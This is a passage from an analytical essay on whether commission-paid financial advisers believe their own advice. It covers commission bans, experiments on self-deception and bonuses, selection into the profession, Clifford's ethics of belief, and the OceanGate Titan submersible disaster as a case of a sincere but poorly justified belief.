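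They can also argue that removing commissions makes funds cheaper whatever advisers believe. A fund company that pays commissions has to recover the money from investors, and advisers may ignore a rival that cuts its fees by paying them less. Without commissions, companies have more reason to compete on price. *Regulating commission based financial advice*, which studies a natural experiment, found that fund expense ratios fell sharply after a reform. Funds whose investors were sensitive to price received 35% larger inflows. The paper's explanation is that lower distribution costs led to price competition. An adviser who still believes in active funds would then at least recommend cheaper ones.

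Stricter legal duties seem to help as well. *Beyond Performance* (Previtero and Xing, 2025) cites two studies of deferred annuities, which turn savings into income later in life. Advisers with a fiduciary duty sold fewer expensive annuities, and their clients earned better returns for the risk they took.

Estimates of the total gain are less reliable. The US Council of Economic Advisers concluded in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would add one percentage point a year to returns on retirement accounts, as Linnainmaa and colleagues note in their published article. *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022), from the investor campaign group BETTER FINANCE, cites research in which every 1% paid in commission was associated with a loss of 1.4% in returns before fees, and other studies that found a loss of 0.5% after fees. These figures can overstate what a ban would achieve,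 because an adviser who likes poor funds may keep choosing them after commissions end.

This is Linnainmaa and colleagues' main objection. A regulator who wanted to go beyond changing pay would have to decide what good advice is and make advisers give it against their own judgment. In the 2015 draft, the researchers suggest telling clients what they pay and how their investments have done against a cheap passive alternative, so that clients can look for better advisers. The Spanish clients who understood funds were harder to influence, but only 32% of those who answered the question said they understood them, so many clients might not know how to use the comparison.

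Defenders of commissions also argue that the payments cover more than picking funds. Alessandro Previtero, who worked on the Canadian studies, and Ran Xing used the same dealers' records to examine what clients were paying for. Advisers' income depended mainly on how many clients they had and how many kinds of account each client held, such as retirement and college savings accounts. Investment performance made no significant difference. Previtero and Xing treat the number of accounts as a sign of financial planning, which can include budgeting, taxes, insurance and wills. About 8.8% of clients left each year, which implies that the average client would stay for more than 11 years. The researchers doubt that clients would stay that long and add money if the advice were worthless.

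For the median client, with 23,500 Canadian dollars invested, an extra 1% a year costs 235 dollars, or about six and a half hours' pay for the average Canadian employee. Some people would gladly pay that for help with a pension and a tax return. Previtero and Xing don't try to establish whether the price is fair. A client's loyalty doesn't show that it is, either. Among the Spanish firm's existing clients, the longest-standing were more easily influenced by their advisers' pay than the rest.

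There is better evidence that some of this help is valuable. In *Financial Advice and Retirement Savings*, Schmid, Hoechle and colleagues (2026) found that advisers got clients to use tax-advantaged retirement accounts. The retirement funds did better after tax than plausible alternatives, and there was no sign that clients had cut their other savings or run short of cash. Someone who loses an adviser may lose this benefit too. Previtero and Xing point to Canadian evidence that stricter oversight of fund dealers made people less likely to have an adviser, especially people with small accounts. An adviser who can't charge a small client enough to cover the cost of a meeting has reason to drop that client.

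The German fund industry's association, BVI, argues that bans have achieved little. Its *Effects of inducement bans* (2023) reports that households in European countries without a ban earned an average of 0.50% a quarter from 2014, compared with 0.57% in the Netherlands and 0.33% in the United Kingdom, which both had bans. The association attributes only about 0.04 percentage points of the Dutch return to the ban, and suggests that Brexit may have lowered the British return. Its members sell funds through advisers on commission, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, its Dutch estimate amounts to a modest gain of about 0.16 percentage points a year.

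The Spanish reform provides strong evidence on whether pay affects which active funds advisers choose, but it gave them no reason to recommend an index fund. They still earned twice as much from a fund that charged twice as much, and nothing from a client who took the money elsewhere. The Canadian advisers who kept buying active funds after leaving the industry suggest that many would keep recommending them without a commission. Removing commissions is therefore more likely to make active funds cheaper and change which ones advisers choose than to make advisers stop recommending them.

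## Self-deception and selection: how pay and belief come to agree

Most of the Canadian advisers seem to have believed in the kind of fund that earned them a living. It is unlikely that thousands of people in one trade each weighed the evidence and arrived at the belief that paid best. Pay may change what individual advisers think, affect who becomes an adviser and stays in the job, or influence what firms and colleagues teach beginners. The adviser ends up sincere in all these cases, but the explanations predict different behavior when advisers start work, retire or move to a new pay contract.

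### Lying, error and self-deception

Suppose an adviser recommends a fund with an MER of 2.36% to a client who would do better in an index fund at 0.2%. If the adviser is lying, they know this and want the trailing commission. If they are simply mistaken, they believe in the expensive fund for reasons unrelated to their pay, such as a misleading textbook or a fund manager's decade of lucky returns. People deceive themselves when they come to believe something because it is convenient, without noticing that this is the reason. A self-deceived adviser also believes in the expensive fund, but would have thought less of it if the index fund had paid the commission.

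Advisers can't easily tell their own errors from self-deception, because they would have to know what they would have thought if they had been paid differently. In *We deceive ourselves about financial incentives*, Klement (2021) says of recommending stocks for a living, "I have no way of knowing if I am deceiving myself." Klement also tells readers who feel innocent that they are probably deceiving themselves, but this goes too far, because an adviser who had judged the evidence honestly would also feel innocent.

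Experimenters can learn more by randomly offering a bonus to some people and not others, then comparing what the two groups come to believe about the same products.

Self-deception can sound impossible, since a person who sets out to hide a fact from themselves must already know it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, use a model, adapted from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which ordinary inattention makes it possible. An adviser who can't remember any news about a product, good or bad, may simply have missed it, or may have noticed bad news and put it out of mind. Let *b* be the chance that the news was bad, *n* the chance of noticing news of either kind, and *s* the chance that the adviser suppresses bad news after noticing it. When the adviser remembers nothing, the chance that the news was bad is

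*b* × (1 − *n* + *ns*) / (1 − *n* + *nsb*)

Suppose bad news is as likely as good, and an adviser suppresses half the bad news they notice. If they notice 90% of all news but remember none about a product, the chance that the news was bad is 85%. If they notice only 60%, the chance is 64%. In the model, an adviser recommends the product when the bonus exceeds the guilt of harming a client multiplied by this chance. Advisers who notice less news can therefore excuse the recommendation more easily.

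### Hearing about the bonus before or after judging

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, tested whether people judge an investment differently when they already know that it pays them. The participants played the role of advisers, though Klement's account describes them as real advisers. In the first version, investment A had a lower risk and a lower expected return than investment B. Each participant judged which of the two suited the client better, recommended one, and then said which they would choose for themselves.

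The researchers divided the participants at random into groups that differed only in what they heard about a bonus, and when:

- The control group heard of no bonus.
- The "before" group learned at the outset that they would earn a bonus for recommending A.
- The "after" group learned of the same bonus once they had judged the two investments, but before they made their recommendation.

The "before" and "after" groups had the same information and the same pay by the time they gave their advice. In either group, someone who cared only about money would have recommended A, and someone indifferent to the bonus would have ignored it. The timing should matter only to people whose judgment of the investments changes when they know about the bonus.

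Gneezy and colleagues report that people gave more biased advice when they learned of the bonus before evaluating the investments. According to Klement, few of those who learned of it afterwards had judged A the better investment for the client. Many recommended A anyway once they heard of the bonus, but very few wanted it for themselves. Their own choices show that these participants didn't believe the advice they were giving.

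More people in the "before" group judged A the better investment, and 60% chose it for themselves, although the bonus was only for recommending it to the client. They would have passed the sincerity test economists applied to the Canadian advisers. But the much lower figure in the "after" group indicates that many of them would have chosen B if they had heard about the bonus a few minutes later.

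In later experiments the researchers raised the stakes to find the limits of self-deception. Klement reports that participants would recommend an inferior investment, and take it themselves, only as long as they could find some way to justify it. A choice between a safer investment and a more profitable one leaves plenty of room for excuses, because people reasonably differ in how much risk they like. So does a choice between an active fund and an index fund, since some active funds do beat the index. An insurance agent who had worked out what the Indian endowment policy cost would find it harder to keep believing in it.

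### A larger test, with some professionals

Tastes matter less in the game Saccardo and Serra-Garcia designed. An adviser recommends one of two products, each made up of five balls, and the client receives the value of one ball picked at random. Product A has three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so it pays $1.20 on average. A coin toss decides whether Product B has four $2 balls, which pays $1.60 on average, or two, which pays $0.80. The adviser sees one ball from B but doesn't know which version it came from. The adviser also earns a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product.

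Suppose the commission is for recommending B, and the ball is worth nothing. Three of the five balls in the poor version of B are worthless, but only one in the good version, so there is now a 75% chance that B is poor. On average it will pay

0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $1.60 = $1.00

which is 20 cents less than A. An adviser who recommends B earns 15 cents from advice that costs the client 20. Most clients followed the advice they got.

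The researchers randomly assigned 299 people to learn about their commission either before or after they saw the ball. Among the 213 who faced a conflict of interest, 79% of those who learned about the commission before seeing the ball recommended the product that paid it, compared with 62% of those who learned about it afterward. When the better product also paid the commission, the figures were 89% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance.

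The order of information matters, but most of the biased advice did not depend on it. When there was no conflict of interest, 11 to 14% of advisers recommended the product that was worse for the client and paid them no commission, perhaps because they were confused or disliked uncertainty. If that is roughly how often advisers err without an incentive, the commission added about 50 percentage points even among those who saw the ball before they learned about the commission. Learning about the commission first added another 17. Some of the 50 points may also be self-deception, since people can talk themselves out of what they have already seen, but a good part is probably ordinary temptation.

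The advisers' stated beliefs support this reading. After making the recommendation, they estimated how likely it was that B was the poor version, and earned a small payment for a good estimate. When the ball was worth nothing, the correct answer was 75%. The typical belief, worked out from the paper's estimates, was about 61% among advisers who had chosen to see a conflicting commission first, about 63% among those who had chosen to see the ball first, and about 65% among those whose commission did not conflict with the evidence. All three groups underreacted to the evidence, and those with a conflict underreacted slightly more.

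B is the worse product whenever the chance of the poor version is above 50%, so the typical adviser in each group still had the right answer. Pay changed their advice far more than their beliefs. Averages may hide a minority who persuaded themselves completely, and the payment for accuracy may have led some people to return to the evidence they had seen. The authors call the evidence that advisers used the early warning to suppress bad news suggestive but weak. People who already know which product they will recommend may just look less carefully at the evidence, whichever way it points.

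Advisers who saw a $2 ball from B and stood to earn a commission for recommending A showed no clear distortion of this kind. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that these advisers had a better excuse than misjudging the ball, because they could tell themselves that A was at least a known quantity.

In a larger experiment, advisers could ask to see either the commission or the ball first, with a 75% chance of getting their choice. When the request was free, members of the public split almost evenly. When it cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41% of those who could pay to ask for the commission first did so, as did 30% of those who could pay to ask for the ball first. Advisers who had behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first. One explained that this would leave them "less tempted by the randomized drawing of product B", meaning less tempted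 to do what was best for the client.

Advisers who wanted to see the commission first were 9.8 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid it when they were shown it first than when they were not. Some philosophers have argued that deliberate self-deception fails because people know what they are doing, but these advisers still benefited from a convenient belief after arranging the conditions for it.

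This experiment included 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or legal services. Of these, 45% preferred to see the commission first, compared with 55% of the public. More than half of those who preferred to see the ball first said they wanted to limit their own bias. But the group as a whole recommended the paid product about as often as the public did, and it showed the same clear gap between people who chose and got to see the commission first and those who chose and got to see the ball first. The researchers could not verify participants' jobs, but they cite a study that found similar levels of dishonesty in one of their participant pools and a verified pool of finance professionals. Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold for members of the public did not significantly change the effect of the order.

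None of these professionals was advising a client they knew, and their livelihoods didn't depend on their answers. But working advisers may be more exposed to self-deception in one respect, because they usually know what commission a fund pays before they study its merits. In the experiment, even people who saw the ball and the commission on the same screen behaved like those who had seen the commission first.

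### A bonus that outlasts itself

Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, a University of Zurich working paper, studied what happens when an adviser who has taken a commission for bad advice later has to give the same kind of advice without one. Participants acting as advisers saw three risky options with all their possible payoffs and probabilities. Option A was so risky that only someone who enjoys risk for its own sake should prefer it. The clients could not see the payoffs.

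Each adviser made three decisions in order:

1. They recommended an option to a client. Some advisers earned a small bonus for recommending A, while a control group had no such offer.
2. They chose an option for themselves, with no bonus.
3. They recommended an option to another client, again with no bonus.

Chen (2017), in *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice*, gives the results in round figures:

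| | Offered the bonus earlier | Never offered a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended A to the first client | more than half | almost none |
| Chose A for themselves | almost three times the control group's share | slightly under 10% |
| Recommended A to the second client | 30% | almost none |

According to the paper's abstract, advisers who had been offered the bonus recommended A the second time at up to six times the control group's rate. The bonus was a single small payment, and by then nobody had anything to gain from recommending A.

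Chen and Gesche explain this by people's wish to see themselves as incorruptible. An adviser who recommended A for the bonus and then chose something safer for themselves would have to admit that the bonus had swayed them. They avoid this by deciding that A was a good option all along, but then they have to choose A themselves. In this theory, the convenient belief forms after the advice, whereas in *Bribing the Self* it forms beforehand and makes the advice easier to give.

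The pattern has other possible explanations. Some participants may have taken the bonus as a hint from the experimenters that A was worth choosing, or may have thought up arguments for A in order to recommend it and then found them convincing. Others may have chosen what they had recommended to save effort. Some who stuck with A may therefore have been mistaken or acting out of habit rather than deceiving themselves. Whichever explanation is right, the offer of a bonus changed what people later chose for themselves.

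The bonus raised the share of advisers recommending A, the risky option, by about 50 percentage points, but raised the share choosing it for themselves by only about 17. So perhaps a third of the advisers who recommended A because of the bonus also chose it for themselves. Most of the others seem to have known they were recommending it for the money.

The experiment also shows a weakness in using personal conduct as evidence. About 27% of the advisers who had been offered the bonus later chose A for themselves, when no bonus was at stake. Someone who saw only this group could fairly conclude that those who chose A liked it, but not that the bonus had no influence, since fewer than 10% would have chosen A without it. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of those who chose A did so because of the earlier bonus.

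The same caution applies to the advisers Linnainmaa and colleagues studied. If commissions can lead advisers to like a fund, they can also lead them to buy it for themselves.

### Selection without self-deception

Pay can also fill a profession with believers through selection, without changing anyone's mind. People who already hold a belief are more likely to enter, or last in, a job that rewards it.

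Someone who thinks good fund managers beat the market will find it attractive to earn a living recommending them. A skeptic will not, and skeptics who try the job anyway have a hard time. They earn nothing by recommending index funds that pay no commission, and to recommend active funds they have to say things they don't believe, which many people dislike and some do badly. A hiring manager who interviews a believer and a skeptic will probably prefer the believer, who speaks with more conviction.

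These advantages multiply. Suppose one person in five believes in active funds, so there is one believer for every four skeptics. Let believers be twice as likely to apply for the job, 1.5 times as likely to get it once they apply, and three times as likely to survive the first five years. The number of believers for each skeptic among experienced advisers is then

1/4 × 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 2.25

which makes 69% of them believers. A client who consulted several of these advisers would hear much the same view from most of them and might take the agreement as a sign that it was right. Each adviser may have reached the view independently, long before anyone offered to pay for it. Pay has still decided which view the client hears.

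Selection can also bring in people who bend easily. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite evidence that people's social and moral preferences are linked to the industries they enter, and suggest that experts may choose employers partly by how strictly they guard against bias. Their own experiment gives a rough idea of how much character and circumstances each contribute. Advisers who wanted the commission first and got their wish recommended the paid product 19.5 percentage points more often than those who wanted the ball first and got theirs. Among advisers who did not get their wish, the gap was only 0.3 points. If the two influences simply add up, then

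character + order = 19.5
character − order = 0.3

so character contributes 9.9 points and the order of information 9.6. A firm could therefore get more biased advice by attracting different people, by changing what they see first, or both.

Selection explains less in the Canadian evidence than in the invented example, because index funds were so rare in Canada that most recruits would have held active funds whatever job they were applying for. If a population already has fifty believers for every skeptic, selection that triples the ratio raises the believers' share only from 98% to a little over 99%. People can hold active funds without believing in them, but a dealer in that market hardly needed to look for recruits who were comfortable with them.

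There is also little sign that skeptics were leaving. If doubts about active funds had driven advisers out of the job, some of those who left should have put their own money into index funds, and hardly any did. But this evidence excludes advisers who quit before opening an account at their dealer, which is when those unwilling to sell the funds would be most likely to leave.

### Training and colleagues

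New advisers also learn from courses, managers and colleagues. A recruit who believes a false claim they were taught is simply mistaken and did not choose the belief for its convenience. But the firm that wrote the course may have included the claim because it helps sell funds, so pay can be the reason for a belief even when it plays no part in the believer's own thinking. The official study guide for Indian insurance agents, which praises whole life policies, may have shaped agents' beliefs in this way.

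Colleagues can pass on beliefs without the firm planning it. Beginners tend to copy people who have done well, and under commissions those are the people who have sold a lot. If selection has already removed the skeptics, the experienced advisers left to train newcomers will mostly be believers. The firm may then have a strong culture of active investing.

A firm can encourage a false belief without teaching it, by choosing what advisers see first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked other participants to make that choice for advisers. Some earned money when the adviser recommended the product with the commission, and others when the adviser recommended the better product for the client. Those who profited from good advice were more likely to have the adviser look at the product before the commission. People evidently have some sense of how the order of information affects advice, and a sales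 manager who decides whether a meeting begins with the commission table or the fund's record might have it too.

Firms might reduce self-deception among advisers without changing how they are paid. Staff who don't know the commissions could rank the available funds, and advisers could see that ranking before they learn what each fund pays. Advisers would still be tempted to recommend funds that pay more, but they would have to depart from a ranking they had already seen. Over time they would learn which funds pay more, so the protection might weaken for funds they know well.

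The Canadian records provide little evidence that advisers get their beliefs from their firms' training, since clients' return chasing depended far more on their adviser than on which of the two dealers they used. But both dealers could have relied on the same industry courses.

### What each explanation predicts

Lying, self-deception, selection and training all lead advisers to give clients the same recommendation, but each implies a different pattern in how advisers handle their own money before, during and after the job.

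| Explanation | Own investments before the job | Own investments after leaving | When pay on one fund rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Like other savers' | Drops any costly funds held for show | Recommends more of it but has no wish to own it |
| Self-deception | Like other savers' | Much the same, at least for a while | Recommends more of it and wants to own more of it |
| Selection | Already in the kind of fund the job rewards | Much the same | Changes nothing, though different people may apply |
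| Training and colleagues | Like other savers' | Much the same | Changes nothing until the training changes |

The Canadian advisers already bought expensive active funds before they joined, and their costs fell slightly when they joined. This counts against training and self-deception as the original source of the habit, since either should have raised their costs. The pattern is consistent with selection, but almost everyone in Canada held active funds, so it is equally consistent with a widely shared error. The advisers' earlier purchases may also reflect how the people advising them were paid.

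Linnainmaa and colleagues found that former advisers went on investing as before, which suggests they had not been lying to clients. But this does not show why they believed their own advice, because self-deception, selection and training all predict the same behaviour. Self-deception could outlast the commissions. Chen and Gesche's participants kept to the risky option after the bonus had gone, and someone who had spent twenty years recommending active funds would have far more bad advice to admit to.

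Changes in pay separate the explanations better. At the Spanish firm, clients' money began to shift in line with advisers' new contracts around the time the contracts took effect, much sooner than selection or training could have moved it. The rough calculation from the Spanish draft suggests that advisers' own holdings moved only about a sixth as much as their clients'. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, advisers' own choices moved about a third as much as their first recommendations. Neither figure is precise, but in both settings pay seems to have changed what people recommended more than what they wanted for themselves.

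The Spanish evidence conflicts with the laboratory evidence on one point. Chen expected advisers with long experience of commissions to keep giving biased advice after a ban, to protect their view of themselves. In Spain, the old contracts had no such lasting effect on what new clients bought, which also suggests that those contracts had done little to attract advisers with matching tastes. But the experiment removed the bonus without replacing it, while the Spanish advisers got a new contract that gave them an incentive to recommend other funds, and new European rules that gave them a respectable reason to change their advice.

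None of this evidence tests whether commissions make advisers believe in active management itself, since the Spanish reform only shifted pay among active funds and the Canadian advisers were all paid in much the same way. The Canadian advisers may plausibly have begun with the same faith in active funds as most savers, and then had little reason to question it because of their commissions. Self-deception of this kind would preserve an existing belief, so taking the job would not change what an adviser believed. It might be detectable in a market where index funds were becoming popular, if ordinary savers gradually changed their minds and advisers with the same information did not.

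## Honest judgment: what acting on one's own advice can prove

Suppose an adviser recommends the average Canadian fund, which costs 2.36% a year, and keeps her own savings in it. A client who learns this may call her honest, but "honest" can mean several things. She is sincere if she says what she believes. She has judged honestly if she weighed the evidence without letting her commission influence her. Her belief is justified if she has good enough evidence for it, and accurate if the fund is the better choice.

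An adviser can judge honestly without being justified, and a justified judgment can still be wrong. If she studies ten years of a manager's returns with an open mind and mistakes luck for skill, she has judged honestly, but those returns don't justify her conclusion. If she recommends a company because its audited accounts look healthy, she may be justified even if the accounts turn out to be forged.

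### The shipowner

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a man who is sincere but has not judged honestly. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has come through many storms, that Providence will protect so many families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he has "a sincere and comfortable conviction" that it is safe. He collects the insurance after it sinks.

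Clifford grants that the owner was sincere and still holds him guilty of the deaths, because he formed his belief by stifling doubts he should have investigated. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made many more voyages. He thinks the owner is just as guilty in this version, since his grounds were no better and he was merely lucky.

Clifford blames the owner both for suppressing his doubts and for believing on thin evidence. The two faults usually go together, but an unbiased person can also draw a bad conclusion, as the third owner in this table does:

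| What the owner does | Sincere? | Honest judgment? | Justified? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks himself into trusting the ship, which sinks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Talks himself into trusting the ship, which is sound | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reads a surveyor's report without bias but misunderstands it, and the ship sinks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has the ship thoroughly surveyed, but she sinks because of a flaw that no surveyor could have found | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

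In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction between two virtues that people need if others are to rely on their word. Sincerity is the habit of saying what one believes, and Accuracy is the habit of taking trouble to believe what is true, which includes resisting wishful thinking. Williams's Accuracy is a quality of a person, so it is closer to honest judgment than to being right. The second shipowner lacks it even though his belief is true.

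However sure the owner was, he could still have had the ship examined before risking other people's lives, so one might object that his fault lies in what he did and not in what he believed. Clifford agrees that he had this duty, but thinks a convinced man will carry it out badly, because nobody who holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. This is a good reason to distrust an adviser's review of her own recommendations. Her conviction matters less if someone else does the review, just as a surveyor with no stake in the answer can find rotten timber whatever the owner believes.

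Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. As Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, the essay drew sharp criticism from the poet Matthew Arnold and, twenty years later, a reply from the philosopher William James. James argued that people may believe more than they can prove when a choice is momentous and unavoidable and evidence can't settle it. Even if James is right, his exception covers neither the shipowner, who could have settled the matter with a survey, nor the adviser, who can look up the fees and past returns of thousands of funds.

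### When the owner sails too

Suppose the owner takes a cabin on the ship himself. Hardly anyone would then suspect him of lying about the ship. But he may be just as wrong about his own safety as he was about the emigrants', and for the same reasons. Since he is convinced the ship is sound, he doesn't think he is risking anything.

His defenders can reply that a man who expects to sail has a much stronger reason to inspect the ship first. He will pay for a survey if

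*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance, in his own opinion, that the ship has a dangerous flaw that the survey would find, *L* is what he would lose if she sank, and *C* is the cost of the survey. Suppose the survey costs £500. If he stays ashore with the ship insured, a sinking costs him only £1,000 in lost business, so he won't pay for the survey unless he thinks the chance of a flaw is above 50%. If he sails, and values his life at £20,000, a chance of 2.4% is enough.

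So the owner's stake in the voyage can make him check, but only while he still has doubts. If he has already persuaded himself that the chance of a flaw is 1%, he values the survey at £210 and sails without it. The stake may even make matters worse, because someone who has promised to sail and is afraid of drowning has one more reason to suppress his doubts.

### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush did sail in his own vessel. He ran OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers in a submersible called the Titan to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters down. He was piloting the Titan on June 18, 2023, when its hull imploded, killing him and the four others on board.

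Rush seems to have believed that the Titan was safe. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, objected to the quality of the hull and to how the company was building and testing the vessel. Rush answered, "I have no desire to die," and said that diving in the Titan would be one of the safest things he ever did, according to a transcript of their meeting described in BBC News's *Boss of Titan sub firm said*. He was talking to his own staff, not to customers. OceanGate fired Lochridge after the meeting. Rush also put his own money at risk, advancing the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

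He had much less evidence for this belief than he needed. Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but the Titan's was a carbon fiber cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The first cylinder cracked, and the company finished a replacement in 2021. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate did not know how many dives this second hull could survive. To find out, engineers would normally put full-scale models through hundreds or thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate tested the hull in a pressure tank four times. Two one-third-scale models had failed at 3,000 and 3,300 meters, shallower than the wreck. The company judged these models unrepresentative, changed its manufacturing method and built the full-size hull without testing a model made in the new way.

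The hull had survived 14 dives to the seabed near the wreck in 2021 and 2022. Clifford's shipowner also took comfort from past voyages, and a little arithmetic shows how weak this evidence is. If a hull has a 5% chance of failing on each dive, the chance that it survives 14 dives is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%

so a vessel that dangerous would build up the same safe record about half the time. The Canadian investigators also concluded that the cylinder had probably been accumulating damage on every dive. The safe dives were therefore wearing it out.

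Rush expected sensors that detected the sound of breaking fibers to warn him before the hull gave way. From the depth of the wreck, the Titan needed at least three and a half hours to reach the surface and let people out, but OceanGate had never established how much warning the sensors would give. The Coast Guard reports that Rush had said several times that the danger sign would be noise from a hull that had previously gone quiet. The hull went quiet during the 2021 dives and became noisy again in 2022. On July 15, 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan was surfacing, and afterward the hull's strain gauges gave different readings. The company plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the change. It did not take the hull apart to inspect it thoroughly, and Rush kept the Titan in service.

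The investigators did not agree on what was going on in Rush's mind. The Coast Guard blames overconfidence and financial pressure, but says the readings were "either not reviewed, misunderstood, or willfully ignored". The Canadian board, which does not assign fault, thinks confirmation bias probably played a part, with people at OceanGate noticing what fitted their assumptions and discounting what didn't. The American National Transportation Safety Board (2025) says the company's analysis of the data was flawed. Rush could have boarded the Titan whether he had deceived himself, failed to understand the readings, or knowingly accepted a risk that he thought was small.

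Rush's confidence in the vessel did not make him truthful about everything else. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate deliberately told the licensing authorities that the Titan measured 26 gross tons, and that this helped Rush obtain a captain's license. An informal estimate later put the figure at 4. In 2019 the company told customers that it had canceled an expedition because the support ship had withdrawn, but did not mention the crack in the hull.

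The Titan shows that people who risk their own lives don't always check properly, but it is only one case. Investigators report on vessels that implode, not on owners who ordered another test because they were afraid of dying. Rush's own stake may have prompted some of his checks, such as the pressure tank tests and the sensors. But the pilots of other deep submersibles risk their lives too, and the Coast Guard credits the good record of commercial submersibles to established safety protocols, which OceanGate avoided. No government regulator or classification society (a private body that inspects vessels) examined the Titan. Several employees who raised safety concerns left or lost their jobs, and the post of director of engineering was vacant during the last season. Rush's personal stake did not make up for the lack of independent critics with the power to stop him.

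### From private conduct to reliable advice

People who cite an adviser's own investments in her defense are relying on an argument with several steps:

1. She acts on her own advice.
2. So she believes it.
3. So she formed the belief honestly.
4. So her advice is reliable.

Outsiders can easily be wrong about whether an adviser follows her own advice, because they may see only the accounts she chooses to show them. If she tells clients to put 70% of their savings into a fund and puts in 5% of her own, she has not followed her advice in any useful sense. Complete records can resolve this doubt. There is no such doubt about Rush, who made the same dive as his passengers in the same hull.

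Acting on advice doesn't always require believing it. An adviser may own the fund she recommends for show, out of habit, or as a gamble. Clifford himself says that people sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief. An adviser might buy a fund that she thinks has a 40% chance of beating the market because she enjoys the chance of a big win. Even if she believes the fund is right for her, she may know that it is too risky for a client with less money. OceanGate's waivers called the Titan experimental, and Rush told his staff that he understood the risk. By going aboard, he showed that he was willing to accept that risk for his company and his ambitions. A passenger on an expensive adventure might have refused the same risk if OceanGate had described it candidly.

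These other explanations become less likely when the conduct is private, costly and lasting. Few people would spend money to impress others if nobody could see it, and the Canadian advisers who left the industry kept buying active funds when they no longer had clients to impress. Gambling or habit could still explain an adviser's choice of fund, but she isn't lying to clients about which fund is better unless she privately prefers another one. An adviser who wants to show only that she isn't a liar can therefore make a good case from her conduct.

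Acting on one's own advice is much weaker evidence of honest judgment than of belief. Clifford's shipowner believed his ship was safe but had not judged the matter honestly, and laboratory experiments have found that a bonus can change even what people choose for themselves. Since pay can lead advisers to follow their own advice, their doing so does not prove that pay had no influence on their judgment.

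The adviser's defenders can reply, as the shipowner's did, that she has her own money at stake and so has good reason to get the answer right. This is the best argument for treating private conduct as evidence of good judgment. It works well when the truth is easy to find and people lose nothing by accepting it. For example, a pharmacist who learns that a cheaper aspirin is identical to Bayer saves money by buying it.

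But a commission-paid adviser also has her income at stake. On the earlier figures, the average Canadian adviser lost about $3,800 a year on her own savings by investing as she did, and earned about $22,000 from her clients' trailing commissions. If she studied the evidence and changed her mind, she could recover the $3,800 but would put much of the $22,000 at risk. She therefore has a stronger financial reason to avoid checking than to check. Rush was in a similar position. At the 2018 meeting he said he could think of fifty reasons why "we have to call it off and we fail as a company." A thorough inspection might have saved his life, but it might also have ended his business.

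An adviser could avoid the conflict by checking her advice privately, keeping her job and moving only her own savings into index funds. If many advisers did this, their personal stake would be improving their judgment, though their clients would not benefit. The Canadian records contain little sign that advisers do this.

Finally, people can weigh their evidence honestly and still give unreliable advice, because the evidence is misleading or they lack the training to understand it. OceanGate's last director of engineering had a background in electronics and software, not in mechanical engineering or materials. The Canadian board thought that by 2023 the company probably had too little expertise left to see how dangerous its shortage of experts was. An employee there with no financial interest in the outcome might have studied all the company's data and still concluded that the hull was sound.

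People who judge honestly are more likely to correct mistakes that show up quickly, since they have no reason to look away from them. But the Titan submersible's sensors and gauges gave signs that someone had to know how to read, and no other sign came before the implosion. An adviser's expensive fund may trail the market for decades before she can tell whether its cost or bad luck is responsible. In such cases even an honest person needs training, or other people's data, to learn that she is wrong.

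### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much support private conduct gives to each step. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of how real advisers behave. The example has 2,000 advisers who recommend expensive funds. Of these, 40% know that their advice is bad, 25% believe it because their pay has biased their judgment, 25% have made a mistake unrelated to their pay, and 10% are giving sound advice.

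Suppose 20% of the advisers who know their advice is bad still follow it with their own money, for show or out of habit. Suppose also that 90% of the advisers in each of the other groups follow their own advice, because they believe it. The remaining 10% in those groups may have no savings, or different needs from their clients'.

A second piece of evidence is that an adviser already held the belief before anyone paid her for it. She might have owned such funds, or argued for them, years before she took the job. Suppose we would find such evidence for 30% of the advisers in the first two groups, whose advice depends on their pay, and for 80% of those in the other two.

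| | All advisers | Those who follow their own advice | Those who also held the belief before they were paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the advice is bad | 800 (40%) | 160 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Belief bent by pay | 500 (25%) | 450 (36%) | 135 (20%) |
| Independent error | 500 (25%) | 450 (36%) | 360 (52%) |
| Sound advice | 200 (10%) | 180 (15%) | 144 (21%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,240 | 687 |

An adviser's decision to own the fund he recommends is good evidence that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that his judgment is unbiased or his advice is sound. A client who knows only that her adviser recommends an expensive fund should put the chance that he is sincere at 60%. If she then learns that he owns the fund too, that chance rises to 87%. The chance that pay has not biased his judgment rises from 35% to 51%, and the chance that the advice is sound rises only from 10% to 15%.

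The reason is that the three sincere groups are equally likely to follow their own advice. In general, for any two explanations,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one ÷ chance under the other)

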